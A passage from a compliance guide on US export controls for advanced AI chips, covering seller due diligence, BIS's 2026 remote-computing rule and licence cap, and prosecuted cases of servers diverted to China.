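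A reseller buying for stock has no end user to name yet. On the form BIS suggests, a customer can state that it will hold the chips as stock and how likely it is to reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country. BIS does not suggest asking about resale from stock to another American company, the transaction a domestic seller most needs to know about. The seller's records will identify only the reseller unless the seller adds a contract term requiring the reseller to identify each end user before the servers leave its warehouse.

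### Test the order against the business

At this step, the seller asks whether the company would plausibly buy this equipment, in this quantity and on these terms. The general red flags in BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance help with this, such as a buyer who wants a product without knowing how it performs.

Technical questions are harder to bluff through than questions about strategy. NVIDIA sells the DGX B300 in two versions, one with ordinary power supplies and one that takes direct current from a metal bar in the rack. The second needs separate power shelves, which NVIDIA does not include. Each server also has eight fast network ports and comes without cables. A company that plans to join dozens of servers into a training cluster should know which version its site can power and who is supplying the switches. A company that plans to run the servers separately may not need the fast network,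 but it should be able to explain that.

The buyer's salespeople may not know any of this, so the seller should ask for an engineer before concluding anything. But a well-advised smuggler can also hire an engineer or copy the design of a real cluster. The seller should keep a record of the actual questions and answers, because a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a note like "Spoke to customer, use case confirmed."

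### Obtain a certification

Before a company does business with any customer, domestic or foreign, BIS recommends that it notify the customer that the chips need a licence for certain countries and ask for a signed end-user certification. The notice makes it hard for the buyer to plead ignorance later. The certification gives the seller specific claims to check.

Drawing on BIS's lists, the certification should contain:

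- the customer's name, address, contact details, website, line of business and role in the deal
- what the customer will do with the chips: use them, hold them as stock, resell them to a named company, rent out computing power, or something else
- the name and address of the end user, if it is a different company
- the delivery and installation addresses
- where the customer and the end user, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters
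- a list of the items with their export classifications
- a promise not to export, reexport or transfer the chips for restricted military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction
- from a cloud provider, a statement that it does not give companies with headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau access to the chips for training AI models
- a promise to comply with the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and to pass the requirements on to later buyers
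- the signatory's name, title, phone number, email address and signature, with the date.

The promise to pass the terms on is the most likely to need redrafting. BIS describes it as a commitment to "flow-down" the requirements to the customer's own customers and to other parties in "any subsequent reexport or transfer (in-country)". Both of those transactions happen abroad, so a reseller in California could argue that it had promised nothing about a sale to a broker in Nevada. A domestic seller should say explicitly that the terms cover resale, lease or any other transfer inside the United States, and that each new buyer must impose them on the next. It should also have the buyer promise not to send the chips out of the country without any licence the EAR requires, because the specific promise BIS suggests covers only military-intelligence and weapons uses.

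A seller needs to ask cloud providers two separate questions. BIS's red flag covers users of any kind headquartered in China. Its suggested statement covers only AI training, but for all of Country Group D:5 and Macau. A provider that hosts a Chinese retailer's website could therefore truthfully sign the statement and still raise the red flag.

BIS warns that a customer's unwillingness to attest to one of these points may be a red flag. It also suggests looking for errors and omissions, such as a phone number from the wrong country. Because a buyer can sign a false certification, a reviewer would want notes showing which statements the seller checked and how, even if the form looks flawless.

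### Verify the site

BIS recommends a written attestation from the data centre that the end user has authority to operate there and that the building has the infrastructure for the servers. The attestation should come from whoever operates the building, because a buyer who rents space can give only second-hand assurance about the power supply.

A seller can accept the data centre's statement, visit the site, or use an auditor. BIS calls it a best practice for suppliers to visit or to have "independent third-party certified auditors" confirm the attestation, but it does not name a certification scheme. The seller should choose the auditor, or at least instruct it directly, because an auditor the buyer has hired and briefed may visit only what the buyer wants to show. A call to the operator is probably enough for four servers in a well-known commercial data centre, but an inspection makes more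 sense for a hundred servers going to a building the seller has never heard of.

Before delivery, the inspector can check the electrical supply, the cooling, the free rack space and the buyer's lease. Many sites that can house ordinary servers cannot run servers with advanced AI chips. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a rack of four DGX B300s that draws about 56 kilowatts, or about 14 each, so a room that supplies 10 kilowatts per rack could not run even one. The newer DGX Rubin NVL8 requires liquid cooling, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*.

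A successful inspection shows that the site could run the servers, but the buyer might still send them somewhere else. The buyer might also show the same empty hall to three suppliers and order enough servers from each to fill it. To check for this, the seller can ask the operator how much capacity it has already committed to other equipment. The inspector's report on file should include a date, photographs, the measured or contracted capacity, and the name of the person who gave access.

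### Decide, and keep a record

Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* advises companies that see a red flag to investigate and resolve it through their internal process before going ahead. Someone who does not earn commission on the order should make the decision. That person can approve all or part of the order, wait for more evidence, refuse, or take the matter to BIS.

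The record should state each red flag, the question the seller asked, the answer, the evidence for the answer, and why the decision-maker found it sufficient. The seller should write this at the time and keep it for five years. A reviewer may be suspicious if someone completed every box on the checklist in the same minute, or if the explanation for a red flag is dated after the shipment.

One check is enough for a single small sale to a stable company. For a customer that keeps ordering, the seller should repeat the check when the owner, delivery address or business changes, or when an order is much larger than the previous ones. Otherwise a buyer could pass the check with an order for four servers and then ask for four hundred. Renewing the certification every year is a sensible minimum, but it will not catch a company that changes hands a month after signing.

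### An order for 128 servers

Suppose an American company founded in 2024 orders 128 eight-chip servers, or 1,024 chips, to train its own models. It has given an address in Ohio and attested that the site has 500 kilowatts of power, but it has not yet provided its ownership chart.

NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* lists a peak demand of 10.2 kilowatts for a DGX H100, and NVIDIA's *DGX H200* lists about the same for its successor. The order's 128 systems would therefore need 1,306 kilowatts, or 1.3 megawatts, before cooling, which is 2.6 times the electricity the site has. Newer models would widen the gap, since the DGX B300 needs 14.5 kilowatts and the model in NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* needs about 24.

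| Eight-chip server | Power per server | 128 servers | Servers that 500 kW could run | Chips that 10 MW could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 or H200 | 10.2 kW | 1.3 MW | 49 | about 7,800 |
| DGX B300 | 14.5 kW | 1.9 MW | 34 | about 5,500 |
| DGX Rubin NVL8 | 24 kW | 3.1 MW | 20 | about 3,300 |

These figures leave out cooling, storage and network switches. If those add 30%, an illustrative assumption, 128 H100 servers need 1.7 megawatts and the site can run only 37. Servers rarely draw their peak power, as the buyer might point out, but for all 128 to fit within 500 kilowatts, each would have to average less than 3.9 kilowatts, even with no power set aside for cooling.

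The mismatch is the most serious of the problems with this order, and the easiest to investigate.

| What looks wrong | What to ask for | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The site has too little power | What the 500 kW covers, the power contract and the delivery schedule | The data centre operator confirms about 1.7 MW by the delivery date, or the buyer documents a second site |
| No chip purchases before October 2022 | What the company has used for computing so far | It did not exist then, and its cloud bills show that it has outgrown rented capacity |
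| Short business history | Funding, staff and a technical plan | An investor confirms the money, and the engineers can explain the cluster |
| Ownership not yet known | A chart and documents up to the ultimate parent | The documents reach the top, and the payments come from where they should |
| It may rent out spare capacity | Who the users will be | It will have none, or it can show how it checks where they have their headquarters |

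If the documents show a Chinese parent, the seller may still go ahead, but it would want firmer evidence that the servers will stay in Ohio.

The 500-kilowatt figure could have several innocent explanations. It might cover only the first phase of a larger building or one hall of a site with several, or it might be a mistake. The seller should call the operator, ask how much power this tenant has under contract and from what date, and get the answer in writing.

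Some answers would add to the seller's concerns. If the buyer says it will resell the servers it cannot power, the order is partly a resale, and the seller needs the next company's name and address. If the buyer says it is upgrading its power supply soon, that does not resolve the problem without a contract and a date. If the buyer wants to keep about 90 servers in a warehouse in the meantime, the seller should ask why it is paying for expensive equipment it cannot switch on.

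If the operator confirms that 500 kilowatts are available now and the rest will follow in six months, the seller can split the order. It could deliver 36 H100 servers, which would need about 480 kilowatts including the assumed cooling, and hold back the other 92 until the new supply is working. This would leave a dishonest buyer with 288 chips instead of 1,024, and an honest buyer would lose little because it could not have run the other 92 servers yet. Before shipping the second batch, the seller should confirm that the first 36 servers are running in Ohio.

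In a good file, a reviewer would find the calculation, the emails with the operator, the ownership documents and a dated decision to deliver in two stages. A bad file would contain the 500-kilowatt attestation and the invoice for 128 servers but no sign that anyone had compared them, and the seller would have trouble explaining why it asked for the attestation.

### The 10-megawatt line

BIS recommends checking whether a data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing AI chips, and scrutinising sites at or above that level more closely. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) highlights this threshold as a specific new addition to guidance that mostly repeats BIS's older advice. BIS is concerned that a site this large could provide enough computing power to train AI models for companies in China or other embargoed countries, including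 models with military-intelligence or weapons uses. BIS does not say what the extra scrutiny should involve, but an inspection and a review of the largest cloud users would be reasonable.

Ten megawatts can power roughly 3,300 to 7,800 chips, depending on the model. BIS's wording appears to count only the servers' power. If a seller instead applies the threshold to a site's total power supply, and cooling and other equipment again add 30%, the range falls to about 2,600 to 6,000.

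A limit in megawatts allows more computing power with each generation of chips. Newer chips use more electricity, so fewer of them fit under the limit, but their computing power has grown faster than their electricity use. By NVIDIA's headline figures for 8-bit numbers, 10 megawatts of Rubin servers have nearly twice the computing power of 10 megawatts of H200 servers. The true difference may be larger, because the H200 figure assumes sparsity.

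The 128 servers would draw far less than 10 megawatts, as would most orders from a small company planning to smuggle chips, because a smuggler does not need a data centre. The power check can expose a buyer who has nowhere to run the servers. The 10-megawatt threshold serves a different purpose, which is to focus scrutiny on genuine data centres that may have the wrong customers.

For exports, BIS's November 2026 rule sets a much lower threshold for remote computing, about 758 H100s, which is smaller than the order in the example and corresponds to roughly one megawatt. The threshold applies whatever the size of the building, and Morrison Foerster note that the rule adds together data centres that work as a linked whole. A domestic seller that waits for 10 megawatts before asking about cloud users is using a threshold about ten times as high.

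## Selling to US buyers who will use or send chips abroad

Suppose a cloud company in Texas buys 1,000 H200 chips, takes delivery in Dallas, and later ships 400 of them to a data centre it runs in Johor, Malaysia. The sale was domestic, but the shipment to Johor is an export. As the exporter, the cloud company has to work out whether it needs a licence from BIS. That depends on which country the chips are going to, where the recipient and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and who will rent the computing power.

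The seller in Dallas doesn't need a licence whatever the answers are, but it has good reasons to ask. General Prohibition Ten forbids it to complete the sale if it knows the buyer will export the chips without a required licence, and it can't recognise that situation without knowing which exports require one. If the buyer asks for delivery straight to Johor, the seller itself may be the exporter. If the seller wants to sell the same product to China, it will have to tell BIS how many units it has shipped for use in the United States.

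Sellers can get these facts most easily before delivery, because a buyer who already has the chips may not answer questions. The customer certification covers most of these facts, but a domestic seller should also ask directly whether any chips will leave the country and, if so, which site they will go to.

### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

For most of the time since 2022, a Chinese company that could not import AI chips could rent them in another country. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS changed this position on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule that took effect immediately. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19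 January 2027. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

Under the new § 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips in-country if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

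The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is also 15,832. NVIDIA's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | In eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

The threshold applies to the computing power these customers get, not to the size of the data centre. The operator of a site with 10,000 H200s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. The 400 chips in Johor total 6.3 million TPP, so if Johor were the Texan company's only site, the company could rent all of them to Chinese customers without needing a licence under § 744.24.

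An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer's computing between buildings that work together. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If the Texan company also rented Chinese companies another 400 H200s in a Singapore data center linked to the one in Johor, the total would be 12.7 million TPP.

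The licence requirement can also arise after the chips have left the United States. If an overseas data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. The exporter's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction, but BIS also requires exporters and data centres to do "robust due diligence" on their customers. A seller shipping abroad would therefore be unwise to accept "cloud services" as a full description of the buyer's business.

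Data centres that were already supplying this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than its usual presumption of denial for shipping the chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary.

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exception could be hard to police, since a company can use the same chips to train a language model. An operator relying on the exception would need a way to check what the customer is running, or at least a contract that limits what the customer can run.

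### Whether § 744.24 covers data centres in the United States

Suppose a data centre in Virginia rents 800 H200s to a Chinese company. A seller delivering those chips to Virginia almost certainly does not need a licence under § 744.24. However, BIS writes in the rule's preamble that the control covers data centres "wherever located", which could include Virginia.

However, the control applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It does not cover a delivery to Virginia, whether the chips come from California or from a factory in Taiwan. It also does not cover renting the chips there to a new customer, because an in-country transfer can only take place abroad.

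BIS's descriptions of the rule mostly fit this reading. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers" and its press release to data centres in "third countries". The sentence about the 90-day deadline refers to "any data center", but a data centre in Virginia would have no export to license. The threat of future export restrictions would also have little effect on it unless it had sites abroad.

A Chinese company can therefore still rent thousands of AI chips in the United States without anyone needing a licence under this rule. BIS's red flags about cloud users still apply to the seller, as do the prohibitions on knowingly supporting weapons programmes and military-intelligence users. Wiley judges that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but doesn't entirely overturn it.

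Computing power in the United States might still count towards the licence threshold for an export. Suppose the Texan company links the 600 chips it kept in Dallas with the 400 in Johor and rents all 1,000 to a Chinese company, for a total of 15.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centres is not limited to foreign ones. If the company already had this plan when it shipped the 400 chips to Johor, it needed a licence to send them if BIS counts the Dallas chips, but not if BIS counts only those in Johor. A company in this position should ask BIS before shipping.

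### The five countries and the exclusion for American companies

The November rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for countries in Country Groups D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (arms embargoes). These requirements apply even to a single chip, unlike those in § 744.24.

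The requirement for the five new countries does not apply to American companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion applies if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent that is. The company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report to BIS. The Texan company therefore has to report if it ships its own chips to Johor. If its supplier exports them there instead, the supplier has to report and must be able to show that the customer qualifies for the exclusion.

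Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, says that the reporting duty is in § 743.10 of the EAR and that reports are monthly. Gayed gives 1 December 2026 as both the start of the first reporting cycle and the first deadline. An exporter that has already used the exclusion should promptly check § 743.10 for the correct deadline, because the exclusion depends on reporting.

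The exclusion removes only the licence requirement for the five countries, so an American company still needs a licence if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP in Johor to Chinese companies. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary might argue that it qualifies because its own headquarters is in the United States. Even if BIS agreed, the subsidiary would still need a licence under the separate requirement for companies with Chinese parents.

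The table shows how the rules would apply to several buyers that take delivery in the United States, assuming no blacklisted party or prohibited military use is involved.

| Buyer | What it does with the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Sends them to its own site in Malaysia, with no Chinese users | No, but it must report |
| American cloud company | Sends them to Malaysia to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese company for AI training | Yes, under § 744.24 |
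| American cloud company | Keeps them in Virginia and rents 800 H200s to a Chinese company | No, because there is no export |
| Singaporean company | Sends them to its own site in Singapore | Yes, because of the destination |
| Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company | Sends them to its site in Malaysia | Yes, because of its parent |
| Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company | Keeps them in Texas | No, because there is no export |

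All six could start as the same order for delivery to an American address, and the invoice would not show which buyers will later need a licence.

BIS is worried about diversion through the five countries, so it is also putting pressure on their governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions or further licence requirements. An American buyer planning a data centre in one of the five countries therefore can't be sure it can send a second batch of chips on the same terms as the first.

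### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that exporters still need a licence to send AI chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Many exporters had been unsure about this for a year.

The confusion came from how BIS organised its rules. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the requirement began in November 2023 as an end-user control in § 744.23(a)(3). In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips (entry 3A090.a) into § 742.6, which contained the rule's new worldwide licensing system. Four months later, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

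An exporter could therefore argue that BIS had stopped enforcing the requirement for those chips, because the old provision no longer covered them and the new one belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had promised not to enforce. BIS answered in May 2026 that the requirement was older than that rule, so the promise had never covered it. On this view, BIS had suspended only the new country-based requirements, and only for transactions that did not involve companies with headquarters or parents in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

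BIS has the stronger argument on the history. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), published nine months before the AI Diffusion Rule, amended the limits on licence exceptions to mention companies with headquarters or parents in these places, "wherever located". A licence exception lets an exporter ship something that would otherwise need a licence, so limiting the exceptions for these companies would have had little point if exports to them did not need a licence.

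BIS had also strongly hinted before the May guidance that the licence requirement still applied. When it revised its China policy on 15 January 2026, it said it was maintaining a presumption of denial for exports to these companies outside China. BIS would not need a policy for reviewing licence applications if exporters did not have to apply. After that date, a careful exporter would have found it hard to believe that the requirement had lapsed.

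The exporters' position is more sympathetic for the eight months before January 2026. BIS had said publicly that it would not enforce a rule, and an exporter had to trace a paragraph through three sets of amendments to learn that part of the rule still mattered. This is relevant to whether the exporter acted knowingly or wilfully, though it does not make an unlicensed export lawful. An American seller that delivered chips in the United States during those months, expecting the buyer to send them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, could make a similar argument about what it knew.

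The November rule partly settled the matter by formally removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restating the requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. But it also started a new dispute over earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster say that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these projects. Their operators can cite BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014.

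### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Entity List is a blacklist of foreign organisations. The Affiliates Rule, which uses a 50% ownership test, is meant to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. As of early December 2026, the rule is suspended until 10 January 2027, so a listed company's subsidiary is not subject to the listing merely because of who owns it.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule makes less difference to AI chips than to most other goods. A firm in Kuala Lumpur that is 60% owned by a listed Chinese company already needs a licence to receive AI chips, because its ultimate parent is Chinese. The rule would matter more if two listed Chinese companies each owned 25% of the firm, because neither would clearly be its parent. It would also matter if the listed owner were in a country outside Country Group D:5, or if the firm wanted ordinary network equipment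 for the same data centre.

The rule does not extend the listing to American subsidiaries, so it would not stop a listed company's Delaware subsidiary from buying chips for use in Texas. But a buyer planning to send chips to a foreign affiliate in February should check now who owns that affiliate, because whether it needs a licence will depend on the rules in force on the day of export, even if they have changed since it bought the chips.

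### China licences and the 50% cap

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export some AI chips to China, with a limit that depends on sales in the United States. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives the NVIDIA H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. The B200 is well over the TPP limit.

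Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, and so does a shipment from the United States to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence for H200s at its headquarters but not at its foreign branch.

An applicant must show BIS, among other things, that:

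- the exports will not delay any order from an American customer or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users
- an independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States will test the chips there before they leave
- the Chinese recipient has physical security and checks its own customers
- the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use.

The applicant must also keep the total TPP of the product exported to China and Macau to no more than half of the total TPP of the same product "shipped to customers in the United States for end-use in the United States". BIS counts US shipments from the product's commercial launch to the date of the application. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes this cap by products shipped instead of TPP, but the two methods give the same result for a single model.

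Suppose a chip company reports shipping 100,000 H200s for use in the United States. Their combined TPP is 1,583 million. If it gets the licences, the company may export chips with up to half that TPP to China, about 792 million, or 50,000 H200s.

Now suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 chips were in fact for an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia. Only 90,000 were for use in the United States, so the cap should have been 45,000. Each chip wrongly counted as being for US use raised the cap by half a chip.

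The effect is greater if smugglers bought the 10,000 chips and sent them to China. The company could still export 50,000 under its reported cap, which would bring the total in China to 60,000. If the company had known where the 10,000 chips went and counted them as exports to China, it could have exported only another 35,000.

| | All 100,000 used in the US | 10,000 went to Malaysia | 10,000 smuggled to China |
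|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used in the US | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Correct cap on chips exported to China | 50,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Chips in China if the company exports 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Chips in China as a share of those used in the US | 50% | 56% | 67% |

A smuggled chip therefore adds directly to China's computing power and also lets the chip company legally export another half a chip. This can happen without the company lying. It may have sold the 10,000 chips to a server maker, which sold them to a distributor, which believed a buyer who said they were for a data centre in Ohio.

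A chip company can't avoid this mistake by using its ordinary sales figures. NVIDIA's, for example, are grouped by the location of the customer's headquarters. For the cap, the company needs to know where each customer intended to use the chips, so its distributors will have to ask.

Even accurate records from the time of sale would not show whether chips are later sent abroad or rented to foreign companies. BIS counts the chips a company has shipped for American use and does not expressly deduct those that leave later. If a data centre in Ohio runs 1,000 H200s for two years and then sells them to a company in Brazil, the chips apparently still count towards the cap. Chips in Virginia that a Chinese company rents presumably count too, since they have not left the United States.

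It is also unclear whose shipments count when the applicant is not the chip designer. BIS asks for the "total number of units" shipped to American customers, which a server maker applying for its own licence might not know. If BIS accepted each applicant's own figures, a chip that passed from NVIDIA to a server maker to a distributor might count towards three caps. If BIS used a single national total, it would have to track all exports to China against that total.

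BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what applicants certify, using any methods it considers appropriate. It can compare the American total with customs filings and with the new reports on American companies' shipments to the five countries. Those records would show some of the chips that left openly, but would not identify a smuggled server declared as ordinary computer parts. BIS also has no routine reports of domestic sales to check against, which is one reason for proposals to widen reporting. For now, it would have to ask the applicant for the buyers' names, then ask the buyers where the chips are.

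## How chips bought from US sellers were diverted

Since 2025, federal prosecutors have brought several cases in which someone bought AI chips from an American seller and sent them to China, or tried to. In some cases the buyer was a US company, so the purchase may have looked like any other domestic sale. In others, including the largest, the buyer was supposedly a foreign company, and the sale was an export from the start. Only the first kind is a leak from the domestic market, though news reports tend to group the two together. The export cases are still useful because those sellers ran much the same checks as a careful domestic seller would, and the court papers describe the results.

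Most of the details come from indictments and criminal complaints, so they are allegations unless a defendant has admitted them.

### Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, California, has acknowledged that the largest case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. The company is not a defendant. The employees are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office. The contractor is Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

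The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the March 2026 charges. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, what to order from Super Micro. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

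The $2.5 billion is the value of Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors gave a value for the diverted servers only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff were told that Company-1 would use the servers itself and were given false records to support this. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the staff put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew, but Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

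The group allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit in August 2025. Some of the replicas were brought out again before a Commerce Department inspection that December, and security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. Sun also lied to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

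It is unclear what first alerted investigators. BIS had placed a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing power smugglers have taken to China.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). He allegedly used his companies to hide that his orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore.

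Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the new indictment, reports that Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around February 2025, and that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and texted him that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If the allegation is true, the check had worked on Megaspeed, and an insider responded by looking for a customer more likely to pass it.

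The four defendants are at different stages:

- Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to an obstruction charge. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, gives September 2027 as the date of his sentencing.
- Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.
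- Chang has been a fugitive since the first indictment. He was still at large on 8 December, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).
- Shao is also a fugitive.

Liaw, Chang and Shao face the same three conspiracy charges. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two carry up to five years each.

### Two orders for Thailand

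In the second case, the defendants allegedly placed two orders for a total of 1,250 servers and received none. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta planned to buy servers from a California hardware company in the name of Thai companies and send them on to China. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* links the servers to Super Micro.

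In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company. Six hundred of them contained chips that need a licence for export to China. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

That month the seller was preparing a compliance review, and English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the thread. In February the chip designer, NVIDIA, tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale never went through.

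English tried again in April 2024. He ordered 500 servers for a different Thai company and signed another certification, which named that company as the end user. This order also failed.

It is unclear how investigators learned of the plan, but they obtained the group's text messages. In one, English wrote that he had faked the company details weeks earlier. In another, Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a message meant to recruit partners.

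Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to commit smuggling and export-control violations. As of 25 March 2026, the charges were in criminal complaints, which prosecutors can file without a grand jury, though some reports call the charging document an indictment. Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March, and the government asked the court to hold him without bail. Kelly and English surrendered on 25 March. None of the three had been convicted by that date.

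NVIDIA told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well". That fairly describes these two orders. The complaint is weaker evidence about the process in general, because an order that passed the process without trouble would not normally appear in a criminal complaint, and because the servers that Company-1 bought also contained NVIDIA's chips.

### EarthMade Computer

Greg Lui, also known as Yiu Kong Lui, owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, California. In 2023 and 2024, he and others allegedly bought restricted servers through EarthMade and sent them to China via Malaysia and Singapore without licences. They allegedly submitted false documents naming permissible end users and destinations (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*).

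The servers were worth more than $300 million in total. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. Between January and October 2024, two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods, so it is strange that these two were paying for them. It is unclear whether EarthMade's suppliers knew who was funding the purchases, or how investigators learned of the scheme.

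Lui had been charged but not convicted at the time of his arrest, though the headline of the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) could suggest a conviction. According to Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), a grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, agents arrested him on 1 October, and he was due in court in Los Angeles the next day. He was then awaiting arraignment on three counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

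### A front company in Tampa

The Florida case involves far fewer chips, but they were allegedly bought inside the United States. In November 2025 prosecutors charged Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho, Brian Curtis Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen, all living in the United States, with conspiring to export NVIDIA chips to China illegally, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

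Raymond founded Bitworks, a technology company in Alabama. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that the group bought restricted hardware through official channels and then smuggled it. Two of the four are Chinese nationals, despite the headline. The group allegedly shipped 400 A100s and tried to ship 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers. It is unclear what they told the original sellers or what documents they offered.

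MLex's *US charges US, Chinese citizens in AI chip scheme* (2025) describes a front company in Tampa and a route through Malaysia and Thailand. It reports that the group received $3.9 million from China, while Tom's Hardware gives almost the same sum as the value of all the transactions. MLex's reading seems more likely, because ten supercomputers and 50 H200s would probably cost more than that, even without the A100s.

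As of November 2025, all four were under arrest and facing charges.

### The cases side by side

| | Super Micro | Zheng, Kelly and English | EarthMade | Tampa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Company-1, in Southeast Asia | Two Thai companies, through English | EarthMade, a California reseller | An Alabama company and a Tampa front company |
| Seller | Super Micro | California hardware company | Unnamed suppliers | Official sales channels |
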